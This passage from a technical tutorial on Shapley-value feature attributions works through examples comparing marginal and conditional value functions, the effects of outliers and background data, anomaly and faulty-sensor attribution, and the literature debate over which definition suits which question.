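Only about 0.3% of real cases have an x₂ more than three conditional standard deviations from the value we would expect given x₁. Fill-in values land that far away much more often:

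| Known value of x₁ | Expected x₂ | Fill-ins more than three conditional standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 92% |

The share rises because the plausible range for x₂ moves with x₁, while the fill-in values stay centred on 0. The share averages 33% over all real cases.

A high share does not always distort the explanation. For f = x₁ + x₂, the marginal and conditional attributions still agree at (3, 3), as in the previous section, but other models are more sensitive to the hybrid points.

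### Two models that agree on the data

Let model A be f = x₁. Model B is the same, except that it adds 5 when x₁ is above 2 and x₂ is below 0. Fewer than one real case in ten million falls in that region, so the two models would almost certainly give the same predictions even on a test set of a million rows.

Both models predict 3 at (3, 3), but their marginal coalition values differ:

| Known features | Model A | Model B |
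|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| x₂ = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

When only x₁ = 3 is known, half of the fill-in values for x₂ are negative. Model B adds 5 at each of those hybrid points, which raises the average by 2.5. Its attributions are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(5.5-0)+\tfrac12(3-0)=4.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(3-5.5)=-1.25,$$

while model A's are 3 and 0.

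Model B's explanation is correct in a narrow sense. The model would return 8 if x₂ were negative, so x₂ = 3 keeps the prediction down. But almost nobody with x₁ = 3 has a negative x₂, and a reader would wrongly conclude that x₂ matters for cases like this one. The conditional attributions are 1.65 and 1.35 for both models.

At (0.5, 0.5), the marginal attributions are 0.5 and 0 for both models, because the extra 5 cannot apply when x₁ = 0.5. The large difference appears only when x₁ is above 2, in about 2% of cases. For ordinary cases with a negative x₂, the two models' attributions differ by only about 0.06. Checking explanations of typical cases would therefore give little warning of a problem with extreme ones.

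Real models can behave like model B, as Hooker and colleagues' random forests did in the corners without data.

### Instances that break the correlation

For f = x₁ + x₂ at (2, −2), the prediction is 0, the same as the average prediction, so the attributions must sum to zero. The marginal attributions are 2 and −2. The linear formula adds 1.8 to the first and subtracts 1.8 from the second, giving conditional attributions of 3.8 and −3.8.

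The conditional Shapley values are larger because each feature value makes the other more surprising. Someone who learns that x₁ is 2 expects x₂ to be about 1.8 and the prediction to be 3.8. Learning that x₂ is −2 lowers the expected prediction to 0. The marginal version compares each feature value only with its own average.

Here the independence assumption makes both attributions smaller, but it can also make them larger. Model A is an example of both:

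| Instance | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 and 0 | 1.65 and 1.35 |
| (2, −2) | 2 and 0 | 2.9 and −0.9 |

The independence assumption raises the attribution of x₁ at (3, 3) and lowers it at (2, −2), so no single correction factor for outlying instances could fix the results.

The model's prediction may also be unreliable for an instance that breaks the correlation, as the forest's was in the empty corner of the earlier decision-tree example. The attributions would then divide up an unreliable prediction, whichever fill-in rule produced them. It makes sense to check how far the instance lies from the training data before explaining its prediction.

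### Extreme rows in the background data

An outlier among the background rows affects every explanation that uses them, because it shifts the baseline.

Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 1 for x₁, and x₁ averages 0 over a background of 100 rows. If a faulty sensor changes x₁ from 0 to 100 in one row, the average rises to 1. The baseline φ₀ therefore rises by 1, and the marginal attribution of x₁ falls by 1 for every instance.

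*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how much the background matters by explaining a linear model twice, first with a single background row of zeros and then with 100 rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The attributions differed greatly because the second background averages about 5 for each feature, which changes each attribution by about five times the feature's coefficient.

Interactions can make the effect of one background row much larger. In the previous section, each feature had an attribution of 0.55 at (2, 1) for the model f = x₁x₂. Suppose one of 100 background rows is (10, 10) and the other 99 have the same averages as before.

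| Known features | v(S) before | v(S) with the extreme row |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The attributions fall from 0.55 each to about 0.10 and 0.005. The extreme row makes up 1% of the background but accounts for more than half of the new baseline.

Extreme rows also make explanations less stable, because a random background sample may or may not include them. If 1% of the training rows are extreme, a sample of 100 contains none 37% of the time, one 37% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) measured how much explanations of deep learning models for hospital patients varied between random background samples. For systolic blood pressure, the total variance of the attributions fell from 271 with 100 background rows to 24 with 1,000. The study did not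 separate the effect of outliers from ordinary sampling variation.

Many users shrink the background with k-means, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP weights these centres by cluster. If the weights are the cluster sizes, the weighted average of the centres equals the average of the original rows, so for a linear model, clustering does not reduce the influence of an extreme row.

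An extreme row should be removed if it is a recording error, but a real person with a very high income belongs to the population that the baseline averages over.

### Dividing an outlier score

The attributions for a prediction do not explain why a case is unusual. For f = x₁ + x₂, KernelSHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 2 at both (2, 2) and (2, −2), although only one of these points breaks the correlation. One can instead compute a score for how unusual the case is and divide it among the features.

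Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*, use the squared Mahalanobis distance. Their value function keeps the known features of x\* and sets the absent ones to their averages. They proved that the Shapley values then have a closed form:

$$\phi_k=(x_k-\mu_k)\sum_{j=1}^{M}\omega_{jk}\,(x_j-\mu_j),$$

where ω_jk is an entry of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The formula is exact and takes only a matrix multiplication, so it needs no sampling of coalitions.

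For our two features with a correlation of 0.9, it becomes

$$\phi_1=\frac{x_1(x_1-0.9\,x_2)}{0.19},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{x_2(x_2-0.9\,x_1)}{0.19}.$$

| Instance | Squared distance | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| (2, −2) | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| (2, 1) | 7.4 | 11.6 | −4.2 |

The last row has a negative share because x₂ = 1 makes the point less unusual. With x₁ = 2, moving x₂ from 1 to its average of 0 would raise the squared distance from 7.4 to 21.

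KernelSHAP averages over fill-in values for the absent features, while the closed form sets those features to their averages, but the results are almost the same for this score. If KernelSHAP evaluates all coalitions and its background has average μ and covariance Σ, each feature's attribution is exactly 1 less than in the closed form. The attributions of the M features therefore sum to M less. This difference equals KernelSHAP's baseline, which is the average squared distance over all cases.

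The closed form has the same weakness with correlated features. When the known and absent features are correlated, setting the absent ones to their averages does not give the same distance as leaving them out, contrary to what Mayrhofer and Filzmoser write. For example, x₁ = 2 has a squared distance of 4 on its own, but the hybrid point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 21. Setting x₂ to its conditional average, 1.8, gives 4.

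Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give an example of how this can affect an explanation. Five features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their pairwise correlations are all 0.9. The instance is (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5). Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 44.9, well above the usual 99% cutoff of 15.1.

| Feature | Value | Share, compared with the averages | Share, compared with an adjusted reference point |
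|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| 2 | 1 | −5.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 15.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 24.8 | 4.9 |

Feature 1 equals its average, so its share in the first comparison is zero whatever the other values are. But given the other four values, we would expect feature 1 to be about 1.9, and its actual value of 0 is more than five conditional standard deviations below that. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's second method replaces the averages with reference values that depend on the other features. It flags features 1 and 2 as outlying, whereas their first method flags 3, 4 and 5.

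Neither answer is wrong. The first identifies values that are far from average, and the second identifies values that do not fit the rest of the case. In simulations where some values had been altered, neither method was best at finding them in every setting.

Both methods need a reliable average and covariance matrix, which outliers can distort. Suppose 90% of the data come from our usual two-feature distribution, 5% lie at (2, −2) and 5% at (−2, 2). The estimated correlation drops from 0.9 to about 0.3. The squared distance of (2, −2) then falls from 80 to 9.0, just below the 99% cutoff of 9.2, so the cutoff no longer identifies these points as outliers.

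Robust estimators avoid this by giving outliers little or no weight. The minimum covariance determinant, for example, searches for the subset of a chosen number of rows whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. *Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser, 2024) extends this estimator and the Shapley formula to data in which each observation is a table or an image.

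### Filling in the least unusual values

*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2023) proposes a different value function for other outlier scores. Its value v(S) is the lowest score that can be reached by keeping the known features fixed and adjusting the absent ones while staying near x\*. It therefore measures how unusual the known values must be even when the others fit them as well as they can.

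The score here is again the squared Mahalanobis distance. If x₁ is fixed at 2 and x₂ can take any value, the lowest possible score is 4, at x₂ = 1.8. If x₂ is fixed at 1 and x₁ can take any value, the lowest possible score is 1. At (2, 1), the attributions are therefore 5.2 for x₁ and 2.2 for x₂, instead of 11.6 and −4.2. Attributions computed this way can't be negative, because fixing another feature never reduces the lowest possible score.

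Finding the minimum for every coalition takes a long time, so Takeishi and Kawahara find it only for the empty coalition and for each single feature, then average those solutions for larger coalitions. On a nine-feature breast cancer dataset with their slowest outlier detector, this cut the average time per explanation from about 18 minutes to 18 seconds without reducing accuracy.

They tested the method on six datasets with four outlier detectors. They took normal rows, changed one feature in each by one to two standard deviations, or flipped it if the data were binary, and checked how highly each method ranked the changed feature. A method scores 1 if it ranks that feature first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The median scores over the 24 combinations of dataset and detector were:

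| Method | Median score |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with eight k-means centres as background | 0.36 |
| KernelSHAP with the eight training rows nearest to x\* | 0.72 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's value function | 0.76 |

Changing KernelSHAP's background rows closed most of the gap. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) also selects background rows that resemble the anomaly. But nearby rows did not help on the lymphography dataset, where both versions of KernelSHAP scored only 0.08 with every detector.

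A second test used real anomalies with no known right answer. Takeishi and Kawahara trained a classifier to separate normal from anomalous cases and treated the feature that KernelSHAP ranked highest for that classifier as the right answer. The two versions of KernelSHAP each had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.66 for the new method. This is weaker evidence, because the reference answers came from KernelSHAP and could have had the same problems with dependent features.

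Conditional Shapley values are another option. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) computes them exactly for a detector based on principal component analysis, which summarises correlated features with a few combined ones. Takeishi and Kawahara later cautioned that a conditional distribution learned from normal data may be unreliable for anomalies. There may also be too few real cases near the instance, or none, to estimate the distribution.

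### Locating a faulty sensor

When a system's sensor readings are unusual together, the engineers monitoring it need to know which sensor is faulty. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, tested whether Shapley values can identify it. For a subset S of the sensors, they define v(S) as the negative logarithm of the probability density of the readings in S during normal operation, so rarer readings give higher values. They don't need to fill in readings for the sensors outside S, because the density doesn't involve them.

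If the sensors are independent, each sensor's Shapley value equals its own score, v({i}), so computing the values of all the coalitions gives no more information than scoring each sensor separately.

Blum and colleagues took two sensors with a correlation of 0.8, added an error only to sensor 2, and declared sensor 1 faulty if its Shapley value exceeded a threshold. As the error grew, the probability of wrongly declaring sensor 1 faulty approached 1, while the false-alarm rate of a test that used only sensor 1's reading stayed constant.

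Suppose sensor 1 is healthy and reads its average, while sensor 2 is faulty and reads A standard deviations above its own. Apart from constants, their Shapley values are 0.44A² and 0.94A². The Shapley formula assigns part of the disagreement between the readings to sensor 1, so a large enough error in sensor 2 pushes sensor 1's value over any fixed threshold. Sensor 2's value is still more than twice as high, so ranking the sensors would identify the faulty one here.

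Comparing the two sensors helps when one is known to be healthy. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization with Accurate Classifiers*, study a case in which only sensor 1 can fail. They define v(S) as the logarithm of how many times more likely the readings are with a known fault than without it. Suppose the correlation between the sensors is 0.9, a fault shifts sensor 1 by 1.5 standard deviations, and faulty and normal readings are equally common. Their formula for the Shapley value implies an error rate of about 5%, versus 23% for a test using sensor 1 alone.

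Fang and Blum report an even lower error rate of 0.2%, but no test could have an error rate below about 4.3% in this case. They also conclude that the Shapley test becomes worse than the single-sensor test when the correlation is strongly negative. This cannot be right, because reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings changes the correlation from 0.9 to −0.9 but leaves the information in the readings the same.

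With a causal model of a system, an analyst can trace a fault to its source. In 2022, Kailash Budhathoki and colleagues proposed dividing an outlier score among the model's noise terms, which are the parts of each variable that its causes do not explain. Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. In *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2024), Nguyen, Tran and colleagues extended the approach to faults in the connections between variables.

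Because the noise terms are assumed to be independent, drawing some at random while keeping the others fixed does not break any relation between them. If x₁ causes x₂, the noise term of x₂ at (2, −2) is −3.8, almost nine standard deviations below its average, while that of x₁ is only two above. The fault therefore appears to lie in x₂. If x₂ causes x₁ instead, the fault appears to lie in x₁, so identifying the faulty variable depends on having the right causal model.

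## Choosing between marginal and conditional values

Because Lundberg and Lee used marginal values only to approximate conditional ones, Aas and colleagues treat the difference between the two as an error and try to remove it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal expectation is the right definition, so removing the difference makes the attributions worse.

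### One model, two answers

The marginal and conditional definitions differ in how they treat a feature that the model ignores, such as x₂ in Model A from the previous section, f = x₁. The features have the same distribution as before, with a correlation of 0.9, and the explained instance is (3, 3).

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 3 | 3 |
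| x₂ = 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

Only the row for x₂ = 3 differs. The conditional attribution of x₂ is

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(2.7-0)+\tfrac12(3-3)=1.35,$$

which leaves 1.65 for x₁. The marginal attributions are 3 and 0.

Both pairs are correct, so more data or computing power would not settle the choice between them. Changing x₂ before running the model does not change the output, which fits an attribution of 0. But someone trying to guess the prediction should raise their guess from 0 to 2.7 after learning that x₂ is 3, which fits an attribution well above 0.

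### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be as close as possible to f(x\*) when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest average squared error. Among cases with x₂ = 3, x₁ has an average of 2.7 and a variance of 0.19. Guessing 2.7 therefore gives an average squared error of 0.19, while guessing the marginal value, 0, gives 7.48.

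Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that two models with the same predictions on all real cases should get the same explanation. Conditional values guarantee this, whereas marginal values also depend on the models' predictions for unrealistic inputs. To show the difference, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The average marginal attribution of sex fell to zero after the further training, but the conditional attributions of the two versions were similar.

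The zero correctly indicates that the new network hardly responds to the entry for sex. But other features can provide much of the same information. For instance, census data can include a person's family relationship, and the value "husband" reveals the person's sex. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses this feature to illustrate impossible hybrid points, such as a husband who has never married.

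If a model is accurate enough, conditional values also measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. If the model's output is the true probability of the outcome given all the features, then v(S) is the true probability given only the features in S. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions.

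Another test had a known right answer. It used 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to 0 and the other fifteen close to 1, or the reverse. A trained outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier would rank the first five features highest. The marginal explanations failed to rank them highest for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

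The marginal explanations failed because combining values near 0 from one point with values near 1 from another creates new outliers, so even a coalition of ordinary features gets a high outlier score. This is strong evidence against using marginal values to find out why a case is unusual. It is weaker evidence on whether they show which inputs a model responds to, because the right answer in this test was a fact about the data.

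### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into a model. True height and weight are related, but a user can type in any combination. The entered numbers cause the output, and this is the only causal fact their argument needs. If a user sets the inputs in S by hand and leaves the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output is therefore

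$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x^*_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x^*_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The do notation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks values that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is therefore also called interventional. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut gives the correct definition, and the method of Aas and colleagues replaces it with a wrong one.

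Janzing and colleagues also used linear models to compare both kinds of attribution with each feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The marginal attributions came closer, but this result was almost guaranteed because the formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments of Aas and colleagues have the opposite problem because they take conditional Shapley values as the truth, so neither set of experiments can show which definition is better.

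Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to conditional values because they give credit to features that the model ignores. Their linear model, fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. All seven unused features still received nonzero conditional attributions. Some of that credit may come from their estimation method, which relied on finding patients who shared the known values. But the f = x₁ example shows that unused features can receive credit even when the conditional values are exact.

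Conditional values can also mislead about the direction of an effect. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is f = 100x₁ + x₂ and only three cases occur, all equally often: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Working through the values gives these attributions for x₂:

| Instance | Prediction | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | −0.7 | 16.1 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | 0.3 | −7.9 |

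Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 1 but lowers x₂'s conditional attribution by 24. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only when x₁ = 1, so x₂ = 0 implies a high prediction. A reader who used the conditional attributions to decide how to raise the prediction would mistakenly try to keep x₂ low.

### Unused features in a fairness audit

Sundararajan and Najmi warn that credit for unused features could lead an auditor to accuse a model of using a forbidden feature when it doesn't. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) suggest in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that such credit can also be useful, because a model that never receives a sensitive feature can still depend on it indirectly through correlated features.

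They demonstrated this with a linear model that predicted death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under marginal attributions but some under conditional attributions, mostly because people with a high body mass index tend to have a large waist. The other features received correspondingly less credit under conditional attributions.

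Frye and colleagues' census example shows why an auditor might want conditional values. A model can treat men and women differently even when the marginal attribution for sex is zero. A positive conditional attribution shows only that sex helps to predict the model's output, which does not prove that the model discriminates through a proxy. An auditor would still have to find out which features carry information about sex and whether there is a good reason to use them. Chen and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

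### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

The title of Chen and colleagues' paper, "True to the Model or True to the Data?", has become shorthand for the dispute. They argue that marginal values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and the right choice depends on the application. They tested this on two applications, one suited to each kind of value.

In their first example, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether loan applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted log odds of default, a rescaled form of the probability, fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

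This result is almost inevitable because a logistic regression is linear in the log odds. Replacing a feature with its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution, so no other ranking can lower them faster. The experiment does show that the difference can be large on real data.

Conditional values can rank a feature the model doesn't use above one it does. For the model f = x₁ at (1, 2), the conditional attributions are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. Someone who relied on them to lower the prediction would change x₂ first, which would have no effect.

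Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), a critique that draws on feminist epistemology, points out that this conclusion reflects a value judgement. The conclusion prioritises the model, as did the test, which measured how much applicants could change the model's output.

The second example came from cancer research, where biologists want to know which genes affect a patient's response to a drug and care little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using marginal values and once using conditional values.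 At every position, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than chance.

If the lasso keeps only one of several correlated genes and drops the one that matters, the dropped gene has a marginal attribution of zero but a nonzero conditional attribution, because it still carries information about the gene the lasso kept. For the same reason, conditional values also credit irrelevant genes that are correlated with a relevant one, so the conditional ranking is better as a list of candidates for further tests than as a list of causes.

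Changing the model worked about as well as switching to conditional values. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a regression whose penalty tends to spread the coefficients over correlated genes. Marginal values then recovered more of the 40 genes than they had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Both examples used linear models, so they don't show how the two approaches compare when a model has strong interactions.

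### Objections to both definitions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Marginal values depend on the model's output at points unlike anything in its training data, while conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists.

To see the problem with conditional values, suppose someone adds a copy of x₂ to the data for f = x₁. The model ignores the copy, as it ignores x₂, and its predictions stay the same. At (3, 3), the conditional attributions nevertheless change:

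| Features listed | x₁ | x₂ | Copy of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.65 | 1.35 | – |
| x₁, x₂ and the copy | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

x₁ is the only feature the model uses, but with the copy included, it gets less credit than x₂ and its copy combined. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results, depending on whether they include a sensitive feature, its proxy or both. The marginal attributions stay at 3, 0 and 0.

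Conditional attributions can also appear to violate linearity when the list of features changes between models. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the attributions for two models do not add up to those for their sum. This happens because they explain each model using only the feature it contains, but explain the sum using both. If all three explanations list both features, the attributions do add up.

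One proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, uses causal knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes its copy, the copy always joins after x₂, adds nothing and gets zero. Kumar and colleagues write that the other features then get back the attributions they had without the copy. With equal weight on the three remaining orders, however, x₁ gets 1.2 and x₂ gets 1.8. The copy's credit goes to x₂, and x₁ does not return to the 1.65 it had without the copy.

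Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply to both marginal and conditional values. The two are the same in a model with a single feature, such as f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has average 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the attribution of x is 2. Since the attribution is positive and x is above average, the person might try to raise x further. But the prediction is already at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it.

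Chen and colleagues answer the objection that Shapley values have no single correct definition by arguing that having two is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in the right context. Their answer does not help the person with x = 1, whose attribution is correct but gives no guidance on what to do. Like Chen and colleagues, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, and they recommend that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions.

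### What fraud analysts found clear

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to people who read explanations. They compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, including real card payments. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases 3,735 times in total. Each time, they saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, without knowing which version had produced it. They decided whether the case was a risk, stated how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

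Three of the eight versions are relevant here. KernelSHAP's own version takes all the absent features from the same background row. Another version, which the paper confusingly calls "joint-marginal", draws each absent feature separately, as if every one were independent of all the others. The third uses conditional values. The results are odds ratios, which compare clarity with the average over all versions, and confidence and accuracy with having no explanation:

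| Version | Rated clear | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features from one row (KernelSHAP) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Participants rated the version with separate draws the clearest, and it was the only one of the three whose clarity was reliably above average. Judging by the reported standard errors, though, its lead over KernelSHAP's version could easily be due to chance.

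None of the versions reliably improved participants' decisions. Conditional explanations made people considerably more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that this will lead people to rely too much on the model.

Attributions that follow the model may be easier to understand than those that reflect complicated relations in the data. But drawing each absent feature separately also produces the least realistic hybrid points of the three versions, so a high clarity rating doesn't mean that an explanation is based on plausible cases.

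The comparison is also somewhat unfair to conditional values, because participants may have been judging a poor approximation of them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate each version so that they could produce explanations quickly. The network for conditional values identified the most important feature correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for KernelSHAP's version and 82% for separate draws. The study also covered only tabular data, and its sessions were short, so the ratings might change as analysts gain experience with a method.

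### Neither definition describes causes in the world

The interventional argument is about how a model's output changes when someone changes its inputs. Janzing and colleagues stress that it is not about causes in the real world. For example, a model might predict heart disease partly from whether a person takes blood-pressure tablets. Stopping the tablets would lower the predicted risk but not the person's actual risk.

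Conditional values do not reveal causes either. If x₂ causes x₁ in our example, raising a person's x₂ by 1 raises x₁, and therefore the prediction f = x₁, by 0.9 on average. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, raising x₂ has no effect on x₁ or the prediction. All three situations can produce the same data. The marginal values at (3, 3) are then 3 and 0 in every case, and the conditional values are 1.65 and 1.35.

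An analyst who knows the causal order can use asymmetric Shapley values, which here keep only the order that puts the cause before its effect. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ comes first, and the conditional attributions become 0.3 for x₁ and 2.7 for x₂. If x₁ causes x₂, they become 3 and 0. The marginal attributions are 3 and 0 in either order, so they do not include any effect that x₂ has through x₁.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use asymmetric conditional values for this reason. They study 845 patients with colorectal cancer and want to know how much genes contribute to predicting survival without a relapse. Genes can affect survival through the stage of the disease, so a model that already includes the stage may seem to gain little from them. In a simulation with four variables, the genetic variable was half as important as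 disease state with ordinary Shapley values and twice as important once genes had to come first. The assumed order alone reversed the ranking, and the attributions cannot show whether that order is correct.

### Matching the definition to the question

A developer debugging a model to see whether it relies on a column it should ignore, such as a patient's record number, needs marginal values. A column the model never uses gets a marginal value of exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with other columns, whereas its conditional value could be nonzero because of those correlations. A nonzero marginal value still needs checking, because it may reflect only how the model behaves on hybrid points.

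**Advising a person.** Marginal values are the better starting point here too, since conditional values can lead someone to change a feature that has no effect. But a Shapley value averages comparisons across many coalitions, and none of those comparisons need match a change the person could make. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a loan applicant with one chosen reference case that has the same values for everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that those features get zero. Running the model on the proposed change, with any related inputs adjusted to match, is also worthwhile. For example, if a higher income would also reduce someone's debts, both numbers should change.

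**Learning about the data.** Conditional values are the natural choice for finding which features carry information about an outcome, as in the leukaemia example. If the model predicts poorly, however, they will be a poor guide to which features matter in the data. They also have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates carry over into the attributions.

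## Estimating conditional values from data

The conditional value function averages the model's output over cases that share the known values of x\*, but a dataset rarely contains a row that matches them exactly. Aas and colleagues therefore estimate what such cases would look like. They keep KernelSHAP's regression and change only how it chooses values for the unknown features. They can fit a normal distribution or a Gaussian copula, give more weight to similar training rows, or combine these approaches.

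### Fitting a normal distribution

If all the features together follow a normal distribution, so do the absent features given the known ones. Their conditional mean and covariance are

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x^*_S-\mu_S),$$

$$\Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

Σ_SS is the block of the covariance matrix for the known features, and Σ_S̄S is the block containing the covariances between the absent and known features. The conditional mean is the absent features' averages, adjusted for how far the known values are from their own averages. The conditional covariance describes the spread that remains in the absent features once the known values are given.

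The estimator computes μ and Σ from the training data. For each coalition, it draws many sets of absent values from this distribution, combines each set with the known values, runs the model and averages the outputs.

Suppose three features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 are known, the formula multiplies each value by 1/3 and adds the results, which gives x₃ a conditional mean of 1. Its conditional variance is 2/3. KernelSHAP would draw x₃ from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

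Many features, such as incomes, are too skewed for a normal distribution. The Gaussian copula handles them in three steps:

1. Replace each value with its normal score, the number at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Draw scores for the absent features given the known scores, using the formulas above.
3. Convert each drawn score back to the value at the same percentile of that feature's training data.

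For example, a known value at the 97.7th percentile has a score of 2. If the scores of the known feature and an absent feature have a correlation of 0.9, the scores drawn for the absent feature centre on 1.8, its 96.4th percentile.

The copula allows each feature to have any distribution, but it still describes dependence only through correlations between scores. In the earlier example of the sine and cosine of a random angle, that correlation is zero, so both the normal and the copula estimator would treat the two features as independent, as KernelSHAP does.

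### Weighting similar rows

The empirical estimator does not assume any particular distribution. It uses all the training rows, but rows that resemble x\* on the known features count more. For a coalition S, it works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between x\* and each training row xⁱ, using only the known features:

$$D_S(x^*,x^i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x^*_S-x^i_S)^{T}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x^*_S-x^i_S)}{|S|}}.$$

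2. Turn each distance into a weight, where σ is a number called the bandwidth:

$$w_S(x^*,x^i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x^*,x^i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

3. Keep the rows with the largest weights until they account for most of the total, for instance 90%.
4. Join the known values of x\* to each remaining row's absent values, run the model, and take the weighted average of the outputs.

The distance between two points is their Mahalanobis distance divided by the square root of the number of known features, which keeps it comparable across coalition sizes.

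The four people from the walking-speed example show the effect. No row matches a man who is 199.3 cm tall, so exact matching fails. With a bandwidth of 0.5, and leaving out step 3 because there are only four rows, the shares are:

| Row | Share in KernelSHAP | Share in the empirical estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 160 cm, 48 kg | 25% | 0.002% |
| 170 cm, 65 kg | 25% | 0.3% |
| 180 cm, 80 kg | 25% | 7.2% |
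| 200 cm, 98 kg | 25% | 92.5% |

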